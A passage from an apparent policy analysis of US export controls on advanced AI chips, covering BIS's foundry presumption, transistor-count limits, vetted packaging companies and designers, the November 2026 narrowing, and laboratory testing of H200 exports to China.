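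5. **If there is no such attestation, treat the chip as a 3A090.a item.** The company must then follow every licence requirement that applies to that entry.

The presumption doesn't apply to items already classified in 4A090 or the .z paragraphs for computers. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or packaging company.

The presumption also removes much of the circularity in the foreign direct product rule, because a foundry must now start by presuming that the chip falls under 3A090.a instead of relying on its customer's figure. BIS added a note to the product rule as a reminder of the presumption.

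The transistor limits depend on the year in which the shipment is completed and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Unclear |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The January 2025 text sets a limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 "or thereafter", but does not mention 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years, but read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion in 2028. Another paragraph, as first printed, required foundries to presume control when the count was "below 30 billion". This contradicts BIS's own explanation, which refers to counts "exceeding" the limit.

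A package with 29 billion transistors is under the limit in every year, even with several stacks of HBM. HBM only prevents a chip from qualifying for the higher limits that begin in 2027.

An attested count overcomes the presumption, but it doesn't decide the classification. A chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 5,000 is still in 3A090.a, and a foundry that ships it without a required licence can still face a penalty. BIS says the count makes the customer's performance claim more credible, so the foundry is again relying on that claim, with one piece of physical evidence to support it. The count also doesn't settle whether a chip belongs in 3A090.b, which the presumption doesn't cover.

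### The approved packaging companies

BIS began with a list of 24 approved packaging companies. It includes the two largest specialists, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, along with chipmakers that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Others, such as HT Micron in Brazil and KESM Industries in Malaysia, are little known outside the industry.

To draw up the list, BIS looked for companies already working on advanced logic chips and based outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and other agencies then vetted each one using public and government information. Other companies can apply through the same interagency committee that handles the government's other lists of trusted users. The committee considers the applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion and its home country's export controls, and it may want to inspect the site. A refusal doesn't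 create a new licence requirement for the applicant.

This vetting helps BIS judge whether a company is likely to be honest, but not whether it has the information. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that only the company that assembles a package, not one that provides only test services, can validate its transistor count. Yet BIS's criteria admit companies that test chips, and the original list includes firms known mainly for testing, such as Ardentec in Taiwan and Doosan Tesna in South Korea. The association asked BIS to tie the attestation to the packaging step.

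The main users of this route have been small and medium-sized design firms without approved status, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Six of the 24 packaging companies are Korean, and they stand to lose business because the November 2026 rule no longer lets designers from countries that need a licence for advanced chips use either count-based route.

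### What a presumed 3A090.a chip triggers now

When BIS wrote the presumption, it expected every 3A090.a chip to need a licence or an exception, whatever its destination. That worldwide requirement ended along with the AI Diffusion Rule, so a chip presumed to be 3A090.a now needs a licence only when any other 3A090.a chip would.

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan has made a chip for a design firm that BIS hasn't vetted, and nobody has attested to the transistor count. A shipment to a packaging company in Malaysia needs a licence or an exception. Since January 2025, the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception has covered 3A090.a chips only if they come from approved or authorized designers. If the chip goes to a German company with no Chinese parent, its classification and destination don't trigger a licence requirement.

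The presumption is therefore less powerful than BIS intended. Under a worldwide requirement, a shell company in Germany would have needed a licence or an exception for its chips even if nobody had discovered its Chinese owner. Under the present rules, a foundry can presume that the chips are controlled and still ship them to Germany without a licence, unless it finds out who owns the company. Ownership checks are the only way to catch a customer with a false identity, because the transistor count guards only against false performance figures.

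### Counting the transistors in a package

BIS gives a simple formula for estimating the number of transistors on a die:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. At a density of 100 million, a 250 mm² die has an approximated transistor count of 25 billion, which is below the limit of 30 billion. Two of these dies in one package have a combined count of 50 billion, which is over the limit.

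A foundry that sells bare wafers knows the exact transistor density and area of each die, but not how many dies the customer will put in each package. BIS therefore applies the transistor limit to the final package and accepts an attestation only from a company that does the packaging.

The sum presumably covers only logic dies. A 16-gigabyte stack of HBM has about 137 billion memory cells, each with its own transistor, so counting them would put almost any package with HBM over the limit.

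The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because no chip packs transistors at maximum density across the whole die. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or about 98 million per square millimetre. Published estimates put the maximum for that generation of TSMC's process at around 138 million, which would give the H100 about 112 billion transistors, 40% more than it has.

BIS accepts that the result may be well above the true number. The formula works as a quick screen because a chip that passes on an overestimate would also pass on an exact count. For example, TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even the largest die that standard lithography can print would have only about 25 billion. A foundry that puts one such die in each package could attest to the count without examining the design.

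For "edge cases", the company can estimate the number from the layout file instead. Suppose a 250 mm² die has the same process and average density as the H100. The formula gives 34.5 billion transistors, but the layout would show about 24.6 billion, so the choice of method decides whether the chip passes.

BIS also doesn't fully define "density." Foundries offer several versions of the basic circuits for one process, some compact and some faster but larger, and memory circuits have a different density from logic. A foundry that uses the highest density figure will be safe but will fail more chips, while one that uses an average could pass a chip with an unusually dense layout.

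### Large processors that have little to do with AI

Plenty of ordinary processors have more than 30 billion transistors:

| Chip | Purpose | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 | Network switches | About 31 billion |
| Apple M1 Pro | Laptops | 33.7 billion |
| Amazon Graviton3 | General-purpose servers | About 55 billion |
| AMD EPYC, fourth generation | General-purpose servers | Up to about 90 billion |

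Most of these transistors are in processor cores, caches, graphics or input-output circuits. Apple rates the M1 Pro's dedicated AI unit at 11 trillion operations per second, about 1% of the H100's 16-bit rate.

These chips don't cause a practical problem, because all four designers are on BIS's approved list and can attest to their own performance figures. The burden falls on an unvetted company that wants to build a similar chip. A start-up with a 40-billion-transistor switch chip can't use the transistor count to rebut the presumption, however low the chip's TPP. It has to qualify through the designer route, or its foundry has to treat the chip as an AI accelerator.

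### How much AI performance fits under 30 billion

Letting through a powerful AI chip is the more serious error for national security. BIS says that if an approved packaging company can confirm that a product is under the limit, it is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Existing chips provide a rough test of that claim:

| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | Transistors needed for a TPP of 4,800 |
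|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 92 | 52 billion |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 15,830 | 198 | 24 billion |
| Nvidia B200 | 208 billion | About 36,000 | 173 | 28 billion |
| Google TPU v4 | 22 billion | 4,400 | 200 | 24 billion |

The old red flag looks reasonable for a chip with the A100's TPP per transistor, which would need 52 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. The H100, which Nvidia introduced two years later, has more than twice the TPP per transistor. A chip with the H100's ratio would reach 4,800 with about 24 billion transistors, and one with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700.

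The lower threshold in 3A090.a is even easier to reach, because it requires a TPP of only 1,600 if the performance density is at least 5.92. A scaled-down H100 would keep its density of 19.4, so it would need about 8 billion transistors to reach that TPP.

Scaling introduces errors in both directions. A small chip still needs memory controllers, links to other chips and control circuits, which don't shrink in proportion to its arithmetic units, so the actual number would be above 24 billion. But Nvidia disables 12 of the 144 main processing blocks on the fastest H100, so its 80 billion transistors include many that are unused. With every block active at the same clock speed, the equivalent figure would be about 22 billion. A designer interested only in AI could lower it further by leaving out the H100's circuits for high-precision scientific calculations.

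A transistor count also doesn't reflect clock speed. Raising the clock by 20% raises TPP by 20% without adding transistors, though the chip will use more power. A high TPP is of limited use if memory can't supply data fast enough, which may be why BIS allows higher counts for chips without HBM. Below 30 billion transistors, however, a designer can use any amount of HBM.

Google's TPU v4 is better evidence than a hypothetical scaled-down H100 because it is a real chip. Google used thousands of them to train its PaLM language model, announced in 2022. Each can perform 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,400. Google gives the die area as less than 600 mm², so the performance density is above 7.3 and the chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds. It also uses HBM, yet its transistor count is 8 billion below the limit.

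The formula might have put this chip over the limit. A 7-nanometre process can fit around 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of nearly 600 mm² would have an approximated count of almost 55 billion. But a company that counted from the layout would get close to the true figure and could attest that the chip was under the limit. The two permitted methods would therefore give opposite results for a real AI training chip.

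The limit for chips without HBM will also become easier to meet. Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card from 2023, has 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM. Its TPP is about 1,940 and its performance density about 6.6, high enough to put it in 3A090.a. Its true transistor count is over today's limit and narrowly over the 2027 limit, but would be under the 2029 limit.

BIS's claim is plausible for the chips foundries are usually asked to make, because most small and medium-sized chips have nothing to do with AI. It is much less convincing for a customer who knows the limit and designs chips to stay below it, which is the kind of customer BIS had in mind when it wrote the rule. 이 describes the same tactic, in which Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia order AI chips from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan and keep each chip's transistor count below the limit.

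The limit still makes evasion more expensive. At the H100's ratio, matching one H100 would take nearly three 29-billion-transistor chips, plus more packages, boards and connections between chips. A buyer with no better source might accept that cost. The count also prevents the crudest deception, in which an unvetted designer orders a very large die and describes it as something harmless.

### What chip companies asked BIS to change

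In its March 2025 objections, the Semiconductor Industry Association mainly asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training. It argued that a rule aimed at much larger chips was creating compliance work for companies with ordinary ones. It suggested that, if BIS was worried about small dies with HBM, the exemption could cover only chips below the threshold that lacked HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a direct connection between dies.

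That narrower exemption seems sensible. A 10-billion-transistor chip with the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000, so the wider exemption could cover chips that meet the 3A090.a thresholds. Without HBM or a fast connection to other dies, such a chip would be a poor choice for training large models.

The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch typically includes a few hundred dies of each design, which the association considered too few to support AI applications. As a fallback, it proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user on each production run. Even if all 600 dies had a TPP of 5,700, they would total about 3.4 million, less than a third of the computing power that triggers the new data centre control. The risk is that a customer could place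 many such orders under different names.

A foundry's own test chips are an even easier case. The foundry makes them to check its manufacturing process, sends them out for packaging and gets them back. The association asked BIS to exclude them because they don't have the functions of a customer's product.

Another objection concerned "dummy" transistors, which foundries add to a layout so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. They do no computing, and the association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count. BIS's instructions for using the layout file refer to "both active and passive" transistors, which could mean that dummies count. A chip with close to 30 billion transistors might then exceed the limit because of structures that add nothing to its performance.

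The order of events is harder to fix. As the association had complained, a foundry may need the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafers. The packaging company would have to base that attestation on the planned package design and on technical details from the foundry, so the foundry would be relying partly on its own information. The association proposed dropping the requirement when the foundry is shipping to an approved packaging company. The wafers could then ship, and the packaging company could count the transistors once it had the product.

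The association also wanted subsidiaries of approved packaging companies to count as approved, since the rule didn't say whether they did. Large packaging companies have plants in several countries, often run by local subsidiaries. But the request also covered plants in D:5 countries, with the parent company providing the attestation. BIS would then be relying on the parent company's word for work done in a country where it doesn't accept a foundry's own packaging.

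BIS has since amended the presumption twice, but the changes it announced don't include these proposals. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, moved a deadline for designers to 31 December 2026 but didn't change the transistor limits or respond to the association's comments. BIS's summary of the November rule describes fewer ways to overcome the presumption and mentions no exemption for small chips, prototypes or test wafers.

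## Accepting figures only from vetted designers

A transistor count can clear a small chip but does not help an honest company with a large one. For large chips, BIS kept TPP and performance density but restricted whose figures a foundry may accept. The figures have to come from an approved designer, which is on a US government list, or an authorized designer, which has provisional status based on its location and what it reports. Since November 2026, unlisted designers in many countries have had no other way to overcome the presumption that their chips are 3A090.a items.

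### The first 33 companies

BIS put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers in January 2025. Many were obvious choices, such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and the cloud companies that design AI chips for their own data centres. The list also includes Boeing, several defence contractors and Block, a payments company that designs chips for mining bitcoin. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is probably the youngest company on the list.

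Most of the 33 are American. The others include Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan. The first list had no South Korean company, not even Samsung, which designs phone processors and makes chips for other firms. In November 2026 the list still had no mainland Chinese firm, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

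The End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that also vets packaging companies, chose the first approved designers and decides on later applications. It follows the procedure for "validated end users", an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers. That procedure has traditionally required a unanimous vote to add a company but only a majority to remove one.

For the first list, the agencies considered each company's compliance record, where it was headquartered, the volume and nature of its chip trade, and whether it had a long history of buying advanced chips. They also looked for adverse information, such as doubts about who owned it. The committee judges new applicants by the same criteria as packaging companies, which also include relationships with American and foreign companies.

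None of the published factors concerns the accuracy of a company's past performance figures. The committee can consider other factors, so it could ask about those figures, but BIS doesn't require applicants to submit a chip design or a sample for testing.

### Applying, and reporting changes

A designer applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. It has to state its identity and ownership, explain how it will keep records, and certify that it will comply with the rules for listed companies. It must already have designed chips or have credible plans to do so.

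BIS's explanation leaves some doubt about who should apply. One passage describes applicants as designers that plan to produce a 3A090.a chip, but a company also needs approved status to show that a large network switch is not a 3A090.a chip. The eligibility criteria are broad enough to include such a company, and excluding it would make little sense.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't join the list, however honest their managers or good their compliance record, because BIS considers them "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. A Chinese minority shareholder doesn't automatically exclude a company, but the committee would see that shareholding in the application.

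BIS treats the statements in an application as continuing representations, so the company must keep them true. It must promptly report any material change, even while the committee is still considering the application. If a Chinese group bought an approved German designer, for example, the designer would no longer meet the criteria and would have to tell BIS. The government can revise, suspend or revoke a listing, and any agency on the committee can propose a removal.

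### Two figures for each chip

An approved designer has to give the foundry each chip's TPP and performance density, in a datasheet or a separate attestation. In its explanation of the rule, BIS doesn't ask for the clock speed, number format or die area behind the figures. A foundry that wants to check the arithmetic has to request these itself.

Approving a designer doesn't exempt its powerful chips from the controls. If Nvidia attests to the H100's true TPP, the foundry has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item. But Nvidia's approved status does let a foundry in Taiwan use the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception to send H100 dies to a qualifying packaging company in Malaysia, which the foundry couldn't do with similar dies from an unvetted designer.

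BIS says that foundries must also continue their technical and customer checks on approved and authorized designers. If a listed company's attestation turned out to be false, the foundry's reliance on it would presumably count as evidence of good faith.

### Provisional status for designers in trusted countries

BIS couldn't vet every designer before the presumption took effect, so it created authorized status for those in lower-risk places. An authorized designer must meet three conditions:

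- **Headquarters:** it is based in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two lists of partners that include most of Europe, Japan and South Korea.
- **No link to an arms-embargoed country:** it isn't located in Macau or a D:5 country and doesn't have an ultimate parent there.
- **Reporting:** it has agreed to give its foundry the information that the foundry must pass on to BIS.

BIS describes the location test in two ways. One passage requires the designer to have its *headquarters* in Taiwan or a listed country, while another requires only that it be *in* one of those places. A Singaporean company with a design office in Munich might pass the second version but not the first.

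The foundry has to complete a vetting form for each authorized designer. The questions cover whether the company is legitimate, whether it or any other party to the deal is on a US screening list, and whether the transaction has suspicious features, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who appears to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry can't resolve counts as a red flag.

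These are sensible questions to ask about a customer, and they might have helped with Sophgo. But a company that looks honest could answer all of them satisfactorily and still report a false clock speed.

Each quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the names, model numbers (if known) and quantities of the chips it sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025, and the latest, for the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026, was due on 30 November. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are many more designers.

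The contents that BIS lists don't include TPP or performance density. BIS can see that a foundry sold 50,000 units of one model for one designer, but it would have to ask for the figures that justified shipping them.

It is also unclear which chips belong in the report. BIS first refers to chips "specified in" 3A090.a, then to chips that are specified or *presumed* to be specified there. A designer that attests to a low TPP is trying to show that its chip is neither. Because reporting is a condition of overcoming the presumption, the safer reading is that the foundry must report chips with such attestations too.

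### The deadline at the end of 2026

Originally, a designer could have authorized status without an application until 13 April 2026. After that, it would need to have applied for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied.

Six days before the deadline, BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026. It wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. (The gap between these numbers isn't a predicted refusal rate, since packaging companies use the same procedure.)

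BIS doesn't mention another extension in its summary of the November rule, and it appears not to have issued one by early December. A designer that relies on authorized status should therefore plan to apply by 31 December. If it applies on that day, its status will last until 29 June 2027 unless the committee approves it sooner.

The position of other applicants is less clear. In January 2025, BIS said that authorizations after the deadline would end 180 days after the application. Under a literal reading, a company that applied in May 2026 could lose its status at the start of 2027, while one that waited until December would keep it for almost six months. In April, BIS said that applicants "may be considered authorized IC designers for 180 days" after 31 December, which would treat both companies alike.

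The two documents also differ on late applications. The January text lets a designer apply after the deadline and still receive its 180 days. In April, BIS wrote that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026". If that is a final cut-off, a start-up founded in 2027 cannot be authorized and must wait for full approval.

The 180 days could also run out while a designer's chips are still being made, since advanced wafers typically take several months. If a designer orders wafers in April 2027 and its status lapses in June, the foundry may finish chips in July that it can no longer ship based on the designer's figures. A designer in Germany could still rely on a transistor count if its chip was small enough.

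### The narrowing of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies have been unable to use a transistor count to clear chips from certain unvetted designers. 이 reports that the restriction covers designers in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, along with Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

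이 describes designer status as the only remaining route. For a company based in one of the five named countries, this appears to mean approved status, because none of the five is in Group A:1 or A:5. The combined effect of the January 2025 criteria and the November change is:

| Where the designer and its parent are based | Approved status | Authorized status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
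| Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan | Can apply | Available | Available |
| The Philippines | Can apply | Not available | Available |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Can apply | Not available | Closed |
| China or Macau | Barred | Barred | Closed |

Some countries, such as Israel, are hard to place in the table. BIS summarises the change as applying to designers in "destinations which face a license requirement" for advanced chips. Israel is in D:4, but BIS has exempted it from that requirement as a closer partner. A small Israeli designer could therefore still use a transistor count under BIS's description, but not under 이's broader one.

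The change applies even to chips far below the transistor limit. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a 100 mm² camera processor for a 16-nanometre process. At 29 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip has at most about 2.9 billion transistors, less than a tenth of the limit. Before November, an approved packaging company could have attested to that count. Now the start-up has to become an approved designer, or its foundry in Taiwan needs a licence to send it the chips.

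According to 이, BIS wants to stop Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia from using a transistor count to get AI chips made. The change makes that harder in the countries it names. A front company in the Philippines could still use a transistor count if nobody discovered its Chinese parent, although the government can add countries to the licensing list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name is different, and "SI chips" are the advanced chips that earlier rules linked to AI. Readers who search the new rule for "artificial intelligence" will therefore miss most of what it covers. BIS issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)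 states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual.

### How foundries and governments reacted

TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It will generally limit these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. This limit is stricter than the presumption, which doesn't cover planar chips made on these older processes.

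Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Reuters couldn't verify how those chips had qualified. If they qualified through transistor counts, the old rule was still letting Chinese companies make some AI chips at the world's leading foundry, which would help explain why the government closed that route.

TSMC is also looking more closely at customers outside China. Its guidance calls for checks on where they operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. The checks cover subsidiaries and intermediaries in places such as Europe, Japan and the United States. TSMC therefore isn't relying on the government's list of countries to find every front company.

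Samsung has paused some shipments too. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that names Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers. Samsung hasn't stopped all chip shipments to these companies, and the number of chips affected isn't known.

Phone chips are a particular problem. Chinese companies could previously avoid a licence by showing that such a chip wasn't for AI. An industry source thought the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production. The rule's effect on these chips may therefore depend more on how quickly BIS handles applications than on how many it refuses.

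South Korean companies are likely to lose some foreign business. 이 expects effects on Samsung's foundry and on packaging companies that used the transistor count to handle orders from other countries quickly. The six Korean firms on the packaging list (Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco) keep their approval, but it no longer helps with orders from unvetted designers from Singapore or China. How much business they will lose is unknown and depends on how many such customers they had and how many of those obtain licences or approved status.

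Korean designers are better off for now because South Korea is in Group A:5, so they can be authorized and can still use a transistor count. But the year-end deadline applies to them too, and a Korean start-up with a large AI chip will need to apply for approval.

Singapore's government responded to the rule as a whole by defending the country as a trusted business hub, as Ang reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). It said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with US authorities. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, but the deadline for designers falls before then.

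### Trusting a company instead of checking its chip

Vetting assesses whether a company is likely to lie, but it gives the foundry no new way to check a particular figure. An honest engineer can still make a mistake, and the committee wouldn't notice, because it doesn't review individual chips.

A company with a good reputation can still deceive. FLIR misled officials about its thermal camera chip when it was an established American manufacturer that would have looked like a strong candidate for a list of trusted companies.

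Still, vetting should reduce deliberate fraud, mainly because a listed company has so much to lose. If Qualcomm gave a false TPP and lost its status, its foundries would have to presume that all its advanced logic chips were 3A090.a items, unless some other route was open. Qualcomm would also face fines and damage to its reputation. A shell company created for one order can disappear, so requiring a designer to have a known owner and a business worth protecting is a real safeguard.

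The approach is also fast, because the designer knows its figures before production starts, and it requires few licences. BIS says that designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and most of them could continue without a licence.

The burden falls mainly on newcomers. A long history of buying advanced chips counts in a company's favour, but a start-up can't have one. Its established competitors can promise customers a delivery date while it waits for a committee of several agencies to agree. The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members account for more than 99% of the American industry by revenue, but that measure gives almost no weight to companies that haven't sold a chip yet.

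These drawbacks depend on how quickly the government can review applications. BIS has already postponed the deadline once, partly because it needed more time, and the November rule gives designers in five more countries a reason to apply. If the committee falls behind, a company could lose its authorized status even though no one has found a problem with the company. Letting that status continue until the committee decides would avoid this, but a risky applicant would keep its access longer.

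The January 2025 rule also doesn't define "IC designer", though it added five other definitions, including ones for foundries and packaging companies. Many chips have more than one designer. A company may specify what its chip should do and hire a design-services firm to turn the specification into a layout. If the services firm is in Taiwan and its client is in China, whether the chip can qualify depends on which company counts as the designer. The Chinese military supplier Phytium used a Taiwanese design-services firm, Alchip, before the US government restricted Phytium in 2021. BIS could fix this by requiring every company with a substantial part in the design to meet the criteria.

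BIS could also ask foundries to add each chip's TPP, performance density and clock speed to the quarterly reports it already requires, and ask approved designers to file the same figures. If a laboratory later found that a chip was faster than its designer had stated, officials would know who had supplied the false figure and how many chips had shipped because of it.

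## Testing chips independently

A foundry that accepts a vetted designer's figures still has no measurement to compare them with. In January 2026, BIS began requiring an independent laboratory to confirm the performance of certain AI chips before they can be exported from the United States to China or Macau. These exports are a small group of well-known products whose figures few people doubt, so they are an easier case than an unfamiliar chip at a foundry. Even so, the laboratory would struggle to prove that a chip can't run faster than its maker claims.

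### What the exporter has to state

The test affects whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a licence application case by case or presumes that it will refuse. It doesn't affect classification, because the chips concerned are acknowledged to be in 3A090.a and the exporter needs a licence whatever the laboratory finds. Case-by-case review, which BIS introduced in January, is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with its memory, and it limits the speed of many AI programs more than arithmetic does.

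BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher observes in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the rule seems narrowly tailored to these two products.

The applicant has to state five figures, and BIS names four of them among those the laboratory must confirm:

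| Figure | Meaning | Named for the laboratory to confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Peak computing power | Yes |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Data rate to all of the chip's memory, inside or outside the package | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Data rate in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except links within the package | Yes |
| Copackaged DRAM capacity | Amount of memory in the package | Yes |
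| Peak power consumption at maximum TPP | Electricity use at full speed | No |

The applicant must also explain any change to the specifications since the model's launch, which should alert BIS if the maker has modified the chip for the Chinese market.

Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues point out in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. A chip packaged in Taiwan therefore has to travel to the United States before it can go to China. Janet Egan and James Sanders note in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that this detour also helps the government collect money. The day after BIS announced the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the two chips. The government can charge the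 tariff when the chips arrive for testing, which may get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

### Every shipment, but not every chip

BIS requires a laboratory to review "every shipment", but the laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. BIS doesn't set the size of the sample.

If a fraction *p* of the chips in a large shipment are faster than the exporter stated, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with this probability:

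1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the datasheet is wrong for the whole model, testing a single chip is enough to show it. If only 1% of the chips are too fast, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including one, and the laboratory would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a false datasheet than at finding a few unusual chips in a large consignment.

BIS doesn't prescribe a test method or a margin of error, and it describes the laboratory's task in two different ways. One passage requires a certificate that the exporter's description is "accurate", while another requires the laboratory to have the expertise to confirm that the figures are "at or below" those in the application. A chip that is slower than its specification meets the second standard but arguably not the first.

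BIS will also consider an application for an untested chip if the exporter commits to submitting the certificate before export.

### Who does the testing

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. A company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country can't control it. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the transaction or benefit from the export except through its testing fees.

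Read literally, the ban on financial stakes stops the laboratory from owning part of the exporter but doesn't stop the exporter from owning part of the laboratory. BIS's introduction to the rule is stricter, saying laboratories must be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers".

BIS doesn't specify who pays the fees. The exporter chooses the laboratory and receives the certificate, so presumably the exporter pays, which would create a conflict of interest. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid themselves. They systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported more truthfully. BIS's safeguard is its power to disqualify a laboratory at any time and for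 any reason. Disqualification would suspend the easier policy for the laboratory's clients until they chose another laboratory.

Exporters have to give BIS the laboratory's name and address, but neither BIS nor the chip companies appear to have publicly identified any of the laboratories. The results aren't public either, so outsiders don't know which tests the laboratories ran, how many chips they sampled or whether any failed.

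According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), about ten Chinese firms had approval to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his estimate covered Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

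*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received H200 chips in August. Each company's licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. If the exporters followed the rule, a laboratory certified samples from each shipment.

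### The argument over the safeguards

BIS presents testing as one of several conditions that make the sales acceptable. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argues that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" will strengthen the American technology ecosystem. BIS also expects the conditions to reveal more about what companies export and to keep China's computing power below that of the United States. According to the press release, testing will verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to assess only performance.

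Egan and Sanders call the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Once chips are in China, the buyer can pass them on or let someone else use them over the internet. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen their own customers, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, while TSMC's advanced capacity is far short of demand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise describes checking end use inside China as "structurally very difficult".

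Reports about the approvals support some of these doubts. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes buyers with empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

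This criticism applies much more strongly to the conditions on customers than to the test. CNAS includes testing in its list of doubtful safeguards, but in its detailed analysis it raises no specific objection to testing and describes it as an independent layer of verification. The laboratory tests the actual chip in the United States before export, so testing is easier to enforce than a promise about who will use a data centre in Hong Kong, though it does not help establish who that user will be.

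The exporter also has to certify several things it can't check itself. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of "certification risk" and predicts that exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" will get licences. A laboratory certificate should reduce that risk for the performance figures, though the exporter remains responsible for the application.

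### How to measure peak throughput

BIS hasn't published its laboratories' methods, but researchers have measured similar chips with microbenchmarks. These are small programs that test one function of a chip in isolation. For TPP, the relevant function is matrix multiplication, and a laboratory could measure it like this:

1. **Choose a number format.** The chip has special instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers, and each format has its own.
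2. **Keep the numbers close to the arithmetic units.** The program holds them in registers, the chip's fastest storage, so the units don't wait for memory.
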